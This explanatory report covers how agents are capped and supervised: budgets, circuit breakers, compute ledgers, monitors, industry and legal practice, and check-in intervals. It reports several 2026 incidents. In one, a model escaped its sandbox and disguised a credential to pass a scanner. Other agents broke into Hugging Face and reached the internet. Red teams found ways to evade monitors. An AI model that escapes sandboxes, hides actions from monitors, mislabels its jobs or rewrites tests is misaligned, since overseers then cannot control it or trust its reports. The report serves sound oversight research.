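Limiting the depth of delegation is also a weak way to limit the number of agents. *AESP* (2026), which describes a payment system for agents, has an adjustable maximum depth of five. If each agent could freely start ten others, five levels would allow 111,110 sub-agents. AESP prevents this by requiring a human's signature for every new sub-agent, which is safe but would be tedious for anyone running hundreds of them.

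Limits on individual agents are hard to enforce when agents can be copied. An agent that replaces itself, or that an operator restores from a backup, could receive a fresh allowance each time. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) therefore proposes limits for the whole population, including shares of the permitted concurrency, which carry over when agents copy or replace themselves. These limits work as long as the software that counts agents also controls who can start one. If copies run outside the harness, only whoever controls the machines can stop them. Reid and colleagues list agent populations that replicate and capture shared infrastructure among the failures that concern safety researchers.

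### When the budget runs out

When an agent reaches its spending cap, the harness can end the run, but this may waste all the agent's work. Anthropic's platform instead pauses the session and keeps its files and history. In Avilla's tutorial, a market-research agent had made 11 tool calls and written nothing when it reached its cap. Avilla raised the cap to $5, and the agent finished its report at a total cost of $1.83.

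With a soft stop like the one in Codex's goal mode, the agent can use its last calls to summarise its work. These calls also use budget, so the developer has to set some aside, for example by ending ordinary work at $990 and keeping $10 for the summaries.

A person can also decide whether an agent gets more budget. AWS recommends pausing long runs at defined points and choosing whether to continue, modify or terminate them. On Anthropic's platform, work resumes automatically when someone raises or removes the cap, so approving more spending also approves the next stretch of work. Avilla suggests that a supervising program could make this decision, which is convenient for a company with hundreds of sessions, but when a program raises the cap, no person has checked in on the agent. *AESP* sends every request for review to the human at the top of the hierarchy and doesn't let a parent agent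 approve requests from its sub-agents.

### Circuit breakers

Compute budgets are slow to stop an agent whose mistakes use little compute. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives the example of an agent that keeps restarting a failing service when the real fault is in a database. Each restart makes the outage worse but uses very few tokens.

A circuit breaker stops an agent when it shows a pattern of failure and hands the case to a human. In this design, the breaker trips after repeated failed repairs of the same object, after repeated refusals under the security policy, or when a change doesn't improve the signal that prompted it, such as the error rate. Until the breaker trips, a rate cap limits how many restarts the agent can make.

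A breaker that stops an agent after a set number of refused tool calls limits how often the agent can look for a way around a block. If the breaker trips at the third refusal, the agent gets only two more attempts after the first. A limit on failures is harder to set, since a coding agent may fail the same test six times before it finds the right fix. A breaker set for network repairs would stop that agent far too early. Neither limit would catch a harmful action that succeeds and breaks no rule. The paper reports no measurements of how often its breaker would trip or how much damage it would prevent.

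### How an organisation can tell whether its caps hold

All these caps depend on software that monitors every call. To find work that bypassed it, an organisation can compare its records of chip use with the capacity of its chips. A thousand chips supply 24,000 chip-hours a day. If the records account for 22,500 of them and the chips were idle for another 1,000, someone should find out what used the remaining 500.

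Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose such a ledger for a different purpose, which is to let outsiders verify that an AI company has moved computing power away from making its models more capable. Each entry would list the chip-hours, chip type, period, and user or owner. Entries for research jobs would also identify the agent that started the job and any further agents or jobs that came out of it, so an investigator could trace an unexplained training run back to the agent that launched it. The company would publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it.

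Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version isn't robust enough against companies that try to cheat, and that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. That may be accurate enough to compare broad categories of computing, but it is much too coarse to find a misbehaving agent. For a company with 100,000 chips, a 6% error is 6,000 chips.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that, by the time agents automate most of a developer's internal research, the developer should have robust tools to detect serious misuse of its computing power. For example, an agent might receive chips for a machine-learning experiment and use them to look for ways around its monitors. The tools could include monitoring systems and compute limits on experiments. The paper also recommends having a plan for restricting or shutting down a suspicious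 agent. The recommendations came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and the paper doesn't test any of the tools.

Clymer and colleagues add that these tools must withstand agents that try to subvert them, unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy. An agent therefore shouldn't be able to edit the ledger or choose the label for its own job. If it can label a forbidden experiment as a permitted one, the chip-hours will still add up, so someone has to check the work itself. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies describe perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research, chosen at random, weighted by computing power. This would probably expose a large mislabelled project, but one that used 0.1% of the computing power in that category would have only about a 3% chance of being chosen.

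### What changes when the purpose is safety

Most caps exist to control bills. According to *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code* (2026), a summary of a post by Willison, Uber spent its 2026 AI budget in four months and then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per AI coding tool. An engineer who used two tools to the limit would cost $36,000 a year, or about 11% of a median engineer's pay. These figures help Uber decide whether the tools are worth the money, but they don't measure how much damage an agent could do with $1,500.

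Most of the evidence for budgets is also about money. Khan collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overspending between 2023 and 2026. In two of the most expensive cases, one user lost about $2,150 and another spent $235 in four days. Khan searched specifically for such failures, so the collection can't show how common they are. The experiments on reservations also measured overspending and didn't test whether a cap prevents other harms.

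Money is often the wrong unit for a safety limit, because an agent can leak data while spending almost nothing. A dollar cap also loosens as prices fall. If the price of a model halves, the same $1,000 pays for twice as much work and may let the agent do things it couldn't do before. Tokens or chip-hours are a steadier measure of how much work an agent can do, and for dangerous actions it is better to count the actions themselves. Zhu and Wang's budgets, for example, can limit the number of times an agent discloses information to a particular recipient.

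*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) gives a whole tree of agents a shared budget for the probability of harm. Suppose an operator accepts a 1% chance of irreversible harm over a run. Before a sub-agent takes an irreversible action, the harness deducts the action's estimated chance of causing harm from the budget. If that chance is 0.1% for each action, the budget allows ten actions. The chance that at least one action causes harm can't be larger than the sum of the separate chances, so the total stays within 1%.

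Budgeting by estimated risk is a more sensible safety measure than budgeting by dollars, but it needs reliable estimates of very small risks. These are harder to get when an agent selects among plans. A parent agent that compares 20 plans and picks the one with the lowest estimated risk will tend to pick one whose risk was underestimated. The estimates therefore need to remain valid after the parent has chosen.

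Budget resets matter more for safety than for cost control. According to Anthropic, the spending cap in its Agent SDK covers only the current call to the SDK, so earlier spending in a resumed session doesn't count against it, and clearing the conversation restarts the count from zero. A monthly limit can catch the spending this misses when the goal is to control costs. For safety, the count should continue across sessions for as long as the agent works on the same task, because a resumed agent still has what it learned and built before.

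The two purposes also call for different responses to a cap that no run ever reaches. AWS treats it as a sign that the limit should be looser, which is reasonable if the aim is to match spending to the value of the work. For safety, a cap just above what normal runs use has almost no downside, and loosening it mainly lets unexpected runs use more resources.

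## What AI companies and other users of agents do in practice

OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 are mostly about automated monitoring and pauses. The clearest sign that organisations limit how long agents work, and how much they do, comes from American banks, but even the banks have not published any figures. News reports often treat these measures as the same, but a pause stops a whole category of work until managers lift it, while a monitor stops only the runs it flags. Neither limits how long an ordinary run can last.

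Most of the evidence comes from organisations' descriptions of their own controls. It shows what they did after something went wrong, but very little about how much harm the controls have prevented since.

### OpenAI restores a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company withdrew its employees' access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had got out of its sandbox and disguised a login credential to get it past a scanner. OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before it published the account on 20 July.

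Before the return, OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures it had seen. It also trained the model to remember instructions better, having found that its models got worse at this in long runs. It gave users a fuller view of what the agent was doing and added a monitor to review the whole trajectory, because a series of acceptable steps can add up to something nobody would approve.

When the monitor detects a possible attempt by the model to get around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the work and decides whether it should continue. The user is also waiting for the result, and so has a reason to dismiss the alarm as false. This check-in happens only if the monitor flags something. OpenAI writes that such models may act on their own for hours, days or even weeks, but its published remedy includes no maximum run time or compute budget.

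OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning the model in recreations of a small set of the internal environments where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is a weak before-and-after test. OpenAI gave no counts, so an outsider can't tell whether the safeguards now catch 60% of such actions or 99%. OpenAI also acknowledges in a footnote that the model doesn't always attempt the same thing in a replay, partly because its behaviour is random and partly because the recreated environments are imperfect, so the old and new safeguards didn't face exactly the same actions. And because OpenAI chose cases it already knew about, the test provides little evidence of how the monitor would handle a new kind of failure.

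OpenAI also assigned the severity ratings itself. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill. The command timed out before it ran, so the "low severity" rating depended partly on luck, though it may be fair for a disposable test machine.

Critics object that OpenAI never published a standard that the safeguards had to meet before the model could return. It could have announced, for example, that the monitor had to catch 95% of the replayed actions and miss none that touched another employee's files. Instead, OpenAI ran the test itself and then decided that the result was good enough. OpenAI's general defence of its approach is that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, so it prefers to start with limited access and watch closely. That is a good reason to start small, but it doesn't explain why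 OpenAI couldn't write down the conditions for a return before it saw the results.

OpenAI reports no serious circumvention of the safeguards since the return. This is mildly reassuring, although the company relies largely on the same monitor to detect such circumvention.

### Thirty minutes to rule out an alarm

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI then halted frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and decided workload by workload what could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI says the pause included some of the training for Astra, its next major model.

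OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced the two-week pause together with a new monitoring system. The pause was temporary, whereas the monitoring is a standing requirement. It works in stages:

1. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. If they find something suspicious, automated investigators with more computing power examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence of activity.
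3. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. If the teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that staff are "required" to pause, which is stronger than OpenAI's word, "expected".

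The best feature of this rule is that it favours stopping the agent when there is doubt. But as OpenAI describes it, someone still has to order the pause. If nobody answered an overnight alert, the agent would apparently keep working, whereas a requirement for periodic confirmation would end the run.

The 30 minutes also don't include the time taken to raise the alarm, for which OpenAI has a separate 30-minute target. An earlier OpenAI monitor also had a 30-minute figure, which Blockchain News describes as the time to review an interaction after it ended. Once the order is given, OpenAI can stop a model's output in research workloads within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from November.

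| Time allowed | Clock starts when | What should happen in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes (earlier monitor) | An interaction ends | The monitor reviews it |
| 30 minutes (August) | The monitoring system surfaces concerning activity | The system issues an alert |
| 30 minutes (August) | Staff receive a critical alert | Staff rule out a violation or pause the activity |
| 35 seconds (November) | Someone orders a stop | The model's output stops |

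Under the earlier arrangement, a harmful action in the first minute of a ten-hour interaction could have gone unreviewed for ten and a half hours. The August system is a big improvement because it reviews work while it is under way. Still, if the alert and the human decision each take the full 30 minutes, an hour passes before the agent is stopped. Critical alerts may well go out faster, but OpenAI gives no separate target for them.

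In August, OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems on its own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. From then on, OpenAI required the monitoring for every use of Astra with tools, including everyday work. It also paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements.

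OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference (the running of the models) that it watches, although this varies a lot between workloads. This overhead doesn't limit how much computing power the monitored agent may use, but it shows that OpenAI will devote a lot of computing power to oversight that leaves agents running. The August post doesn't report how many alarms the system raised, how many were false or how many violations it missed, so nobody outside the company can judge how well the monitoring works.

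The restrictions on Astra also didn't reduce OpenAI's total computing by much. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by about 59% in the following week, but the allocation to other models rose by about 17%, which offset most of the drop. Pausing one model limits what it can do, but the freed chips can run other agents.

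### The September pause and the safeguards that followed

On 20 September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and stopped using them with tools, after a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed both reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October. The public learned of the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

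OpenAI used the interval to have teams of its own agents attack the restricted environments. The agents used previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services to break out of their sandboxes, move between systems and connect to the internet. Some also exchanged messages with agents that were supposed to be isolated from them. OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened the network and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the result as an offline environment for training and evaluation. Unlike a time limit, this environment should limit the damage an agent can do no matter how long it runs.

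OpenAI concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. That conclusion does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit, and a persistent agent with plenty of time and computing power is most likely to find them. As in July, OpenAI itself decided when the repairs were sufficient.

On 22 October, two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported on a three-week exercise in which they looked for ways around OpenAI's internal monitors. They found a method that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their recent actions from being monitored, and two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. OpenAI says it has since fixed everything that affected its production safeguards,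 but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes.

They also estimated how much agent activity the monitors could review. The headline figure was 75% to 94%, which, according to *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026), applies to agents that use the Responses API and run on models at least as strong as GPT-5.5. For internal use of Codex, the figure was 99.2%. The monitors therefore could not review 6% to 25% of the activity of those Responses API agents at the time, though METR considers this range very uncertain. If a monitor is the only thing that can interrupt a long run, the agents it could not review had no supervision interval. A fixed limit in the harness would still have stopped them, provided they couldn't change it.

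By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools. It trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before outsiders get access. According to 日本時事新聞, a job also stops automatically if the monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. For internet access, OpenAI therefore no longer has to wait for a person to decide whether to stop the job, which fixes the main weakness of the August rule.

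People carry out the safety reviews between stages of development, not during a run, so a model that has passed one can do any number of runs before the next. The November post also mentions that OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Holding the model back protects people outside the company, but the effect on agents inside it depends on what staff may still do with the model.

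### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

In mid-August Anthropic still held that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It held this even though Anthropic and Meta had both reported that their own models broke into real systems during security tests, as SecurityWeek notes. Anthropic's claim was about its models' behaviour and the barriers around them, not about how long an agent may work before somebody checks on it. In its products, Anthropic leaves that limit to customers. Its Agent SDK has no turn limit unless a developer sets one.

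Axios also reports that the frontier AI companies signed a joint letter about "pacing", meaning the speed at which companies develop and release models. Pacing is separate from how often a company checks its agents. A company could slow its releases considerably and still let its agents run unattended for a week.

The agents inside these companies got some outside scrutiny before the summer's incidents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not xAI, took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that agents used inside AI companies might act against their developers' wishes. Such an assessment can show whether a company would notice a misbehaving agent, but it doesn't require the company to stop one after a set time.

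### Time and volume limits at US banks

The closest match to the two limits comes from finance. *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (Reuters, 23 November 2026) reported that several large and mid-sized banks had tightened controls on their own agents in response to the summer's incidents, including by limiting how long agents can keep working. The fuller version, *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* (Hindustan Times), adds that banks now also limit how much work an agent can do, to reduce the cost and the potential damage if it goes wrong.

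Each of these two claims comes from a single unnamed source, and neither includes a number, the name of a bank that uses the limit or an explanation of what happens when an agent reaches it. If the bank's software then starts a new run on the next batch of loan applications, the time limit does little more than stop agents that are stuck. The limit on volume is easier to interpret, because an agent that has to stop after 200 loan applications leaves the bank at most 200 to recheck, even if nobody was watching.

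Reuters has better support for the other measures. Four sources describe limits on what agents can access, such as separating them from critical systems. Four also say that banks are reviewing "kill switches" that would disconnect a faulty agent and identify any processes it had created. One source adds that banks are testing backup arrangements for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. Without such backups, a manager who knows that stopping an agent will also stop fraud detection will hesitate to use the switch.

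The banks adopted these limits as a precaution in response to an accident elsewhere. No bank had suffered an incident of this kind when Reuters published its report, so the banks' experience can't yet show whether the limits work.

In October, JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup refused to let customers' own AI agents log in to accounts, while Wells Fargo changed its terms to put the risk on the customer, according to The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. These rules get confused with limits on how long the banks' own agents can work, but they deal with agents that customers bring from outside.

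### What law and company frameworks ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, override its output and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it.

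The article sets no maximum interval between checks and no compute budget. Its one numerical requirement is in effect an approval gate for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data. At least two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

One argument for leaving the interval open is that an hour might be far too long for an agent that changes live servers and needlessly short for one that summarises old reports. But "commensurate" is loose enough that a company could let an agent run all weekend and argue that an alarm and a stop button are sufficient oversight. A regulator might disagree but would have no figure to cite. Article 14 also wouldn't apply to many agents because, as Gardhouse and colleagues found, they don't count as high-risk.

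Company frameworks have other triggers, such as a model's capabilities. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capabilities needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks before the company deploys it, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development too. These requirements are the same whether the model runs for five minutes or five days. An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. The objection to July's return also applies here, because someone still has to decide what "sufficiently" means.

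OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* with the EU AI Act in mind, and the framework depends on legal compute thresholds. In the Act, those thresholds apply to training and don't limit how much compute an agent uses afterwards.

OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53, the state's frontier AI safety law. According to OpenAI, the changes would require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. That requirement is relevant to the Hugging Face break-in, which began during an evaluation. But while it would mandate monitoring, the safeguard OpenAI prefers, it would still let each developer decide how long runs last.

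### The pull towards longer runs

Companies have strong reasons to avoid a fixed supervision interval. The model that OpenAI suspended in the spring or early summer had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI had designed it to work alone for very long periods. The company believes the persistence that makes such a model useful also gives it more chances to do something unwanted. A strict time limit would reduce those chances, but it would also make the model less useful.

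OpenAI also wants agents to take over more of its research. In September it announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI reports that its researchers now use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. A researcher who had to check on each of five agents every 30 minutes would make ten checks an hour and have little time for other work.

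Even a monitor that interrupts only suspicious runs comes under pressure to interrupt less. OpenAI called the first version of its July safeguards deliberately conservative and has been tuning them since to reduce unnecessary interruptions. That is sensible if the interruptions really are unnecessary, but the people doing the tuning will hear much more about false alarms, which annoy users immediately, than about missed violations, which may go unnoticed for weeks.

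The alternative to frequent human checks is also getting less dependable, according to OpenAI's chief scientist. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that the company's ability to rely on reading its models' reasoning is "progressively diminishing". This is partly because the models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and partly because they can do more without writing it down. He hopes to compensate by combining the written reasoning with detectors that read a model's internal activity, like those in the August system. He also expects confidence in monitoring to become a bottleneck for AI progress in general.

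He mainly proposes safety bars that all developers would have to meet, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies, with voluntary slowdowns until those exist. Shared rules would ease the competitive problem, since a company that stops its agents every hour falls behind one that doesn't. The incidents have also created some commercial pressure for tighter limits. One of Reuters' sources says the Hugging Face break-in discouraged banks from adopting the latest models. If enough customers react like that, tighter limits could become a selling point, but Reuters also found that all the major US banks already use agents in areas such as payments and wealth management.

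## What reviewers catch and how often they should look

How often a reviewer should check on an agent depends on how reliably the reviewer notices what has gone wrong. A reviewer who finds every fault can leave the agent alone for hours, but checking even every five minutes gives no protection if the reviewer approves whatever is on the screen. Most of the evidence on how well reviewers catch faults comes from coding agents, and much of it comes from companies that sell them.

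### How often people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with software that Anthropic's customers build on its models. For Claude Code, Anthropic measured how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. (Anthropic calls this a turn, although its SDK uses the same word for a single pass through the loop.) The median time was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

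An hourly check-in would have interrupted fewer than one stretch in a thousand, so it would have barely inconvenienced these users. But the data only include interactive sessions, not the agents that work overnight with no user present, which need a limit most.

People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of stretches compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching for trouble. This is plausible, though Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks that need more input.

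Users mostly interrupt agents for reasons unrelated to danger. In 32% of cases, they supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rate is therefore better evidence that people steer their agents than that they prevent harm.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has similar figures for the company's own researchers. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour range involved at least one human intervention. The hours estimate how long a person would have needed, so the agent may have worked for much less time. The figure excludes failed tasks, and OpenAI doesn't report how many of the successful ones would have failed without help.

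When an agent needs help, a person looks at its work without a scheduled review. As models improve, some of these checks disappear. At Anthropic, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This is good for productivity, but companies that want to replace the lost checks will increasingly have to schedule them.

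Developers mostly want agents to check in when specific events occur. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% when its instructions were ambiguous. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent was using too much time or money, 63% wanted a check-in when time or token use exceeded expectations, compared with 20% of the others.

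### Approving without reading

Approval fatigue is the habit of approving requests without reading them after a long series of harmless ones. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. These high rates are weak evidence of approval fatigue, since most of the commands were probably safe.

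Anthropic's controlled study is more informative. An outside vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for coding work in a test environment. Once per session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

There are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6% catch rate applies elsewhere. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also published the result to explain why an automated monitor would replace most of these prompts in a product it sells. But even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own projects, they would still miss more than half. Anthropic's choice of test setting also doesn't explain why refusals fell so sharply within a session.

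According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had approved actions automatically. In 31, the permission prompt didn't tell the user what would happen. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits anything inside the script.

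Developers who are more careful or better informed don't seem less likely to approve agents' actions without close review. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, which isn't a significant difference. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents. The data are self-reported and can't show what causes this behaviour, but they give little reason to expect that a warning or a training course would fix the problem.

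Asking for more approvals could in principle make an agent less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a fixed number of reviews and then gets steadily worse. With a capacity of 25 reviews and a deliberately difficult set of 125 actions, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 64% of the actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue, and the fatigue curve wasn't fitted to data from real reviewers. Anthropic's later figures suggest that reliability does fall as reviews increase, but they don't establish the shape of the curve or the best share of actions to send for review.

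### Reading a longer stretch of work

Reviewers may pay more attention to a longer stretch of work than to a single command. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. However, users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch faults.

Reviewers can also work hard and still miss the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work contained silent defects, which produce no error message. They ran tests and inspected outputs but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. In the login example, the agent's repair might also let people in with expired passwords. The programmer could run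 the whole test suite, see it pass and feel satisfied without trying an expired password, which would reveal the problem.

Developers often rely on passing tests instead of reading the code. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one large technology company. They found that developers treated test results as guarantees that code was correct, and settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Relying on tests saves a lot of time, but it protects poorly against an agent that has rewritten them.

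*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small errors that had large effects when they reviewed the usual list of the agent's steps. A new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

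Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong answer over one's own correct judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured it among pathologists who first made their own estimate from a tissue image and then saw advice from an AI system. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one. In another 29, the advice led them to correct their own mistake. Time pressure didn't change how often they gave up a correct judgement, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

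People can also trust machines too little. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public, both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. So some reviewers at check-ins will stop good work as well as let bad work pass. Participants in both experiments recorded their own answers before seeing the machine's, but a reviewer at a check-in usually starts from the agent's account of what it did, which probably makes disagreeing harder. Before opening that account, reviewers could write down what the finished work should look like. This precaution would take little effort, although neither study tested it with agents.

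### A formula for the interval

Engineers have long faced a version of this scheduling problem. In the 1960s, Richard Barlow and Frank Proschan worked out how often to inspect equipment whose failures go unnoticed until someone checks, such as a backup generator. John Young in 1974 and John Daly in 2006 calculated how often a long computation should save its work, since saving takes time but a crash erases all work done after the last save. The formula below adapts their reasoning to agents but hasn't been tested on them, so it is only a way to think about the choice.

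The closest existing work on agents is *When Should Users Check?* (2025). It weighs the time a user spends confirming an agent's steps against the time needed to find an error at the end and redo the work. In its preliminary study, participants dealt with errors by reading the history from beginning to end, which takes longer as runs get longer. The paper counts only the user's time, but a safety limit also has to account for the damage an agent does before anyone stops it.

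Suppose a reviewer checks an agent every T hours, and let

- c be the cost of one check, including the reviewer's time and any time the agent spends waiting
- λ be the number of faults per hour of agent work
- h be the damage per hour while a fault continues
- p be the chance that a check catches an existing fault
- d be the delay between catching a fault and stopping the agent.

Checking costs c/T per hour. A fault starts, on average, halfway through an interval, so the next check is T/2 hours away. Each time a check misses the fault, it continues for another T hours. On average there are 1/p − 1 misses before a check succeeds, so a fault lasts T/2 + T(1/p − 1) hours, which simplifies to T(1/p − 1/2), plus the delay d. Adding the expected damage to the cost of checking gives

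**cost per hour ≈ c/T + λh[T(1/p − 1/2) + d].**

A longer interval makes checking cheaper and faults more expensive. The total is lowest where the cost of checking equals the part of the damage that grows with T, at

**T\* = √(c / (λh(1/p − 1/2))).**

If every check succeeds, this becomes √(2c/λh), which has the same form as Young and Daly's formula.

Suppose a check takes ten minutes of a reviewer's time at $120 an hour, so it costs $20. Suppose also that the agent develops one fault per 200 hours of work, and each fault causes $500 of damage an hour. If checks always catch a fault that is present, the best interval between them is 4 hours. If they catch it only half the time, the best interval is about 2.3 hours. The table also includes a column for a 13.6% catch rate, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught. That figure comes from single prompts, so here it only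 illustrates a very poor check. Costs are per agent-hour and exclude the delay d.

| Time between checks | Every check succeeds | Half succeed | 13.6% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $41 | $42 | $49 |
| 4 hours | $10 | $20 | $74 |
| 24 hours | $31 | $91 | $412 |

With perfect checks, looking every half hour costs four times as much as looking every 4 hours, and almost all of the money is spent reviewing work that is fine. With very poor checks, the best interval falls to about 1.1 hours, and the total is still $37 an hour. Improving the checks saves more than adjusting the schedule. Raising p from 13.6% to 50% at a 4-hour interval saves $54 an hour, while changing the interval saves at most $37 an hour if checks stay that poor.

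The delay d adds to the cost but doesn't affect the best interval. If staff take the full half hour OpenAI allows for ruling out a critical alarm, the delay adds $1.25 an hour to the cost in the example, whatever the interval.

The schedule doesn't have to be exact. With perfect checks, reviewing every 2 hours or every 8 hours costs $12.50 an hour, compared with $10 at the best interval.

### When the formula fails

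The formula treats the catch rate p as fixed, but reviewers who look more often may catch less each time. Suppose a reviewer who checks every 4 hours catches half of the faults at each check. A fault then lasts 6 hours on average. Checking every half hour would cut this to 45 minutes if the reviewer stayed equally attentive. If fatigue reduced the catch rate to 5%, as in the late part of Anthropic's sessions, the fault would last almost 10 hours. The two schedules break even at a catch rate of about 8%. Shorter intervals therefore usually find faults sooner, even with tired reviewers, but eight times as many checks can bring no benefit if reviewers stop reading.

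A single irreversible act, such as leaking a customer database, has no sensible value for h because the damage doesn't accumulate over time. Using a huge value in the formula would make the interval very short, but such frequent reviews would be expensive and would still come after the leak. These acts therefore still need an approval gate.

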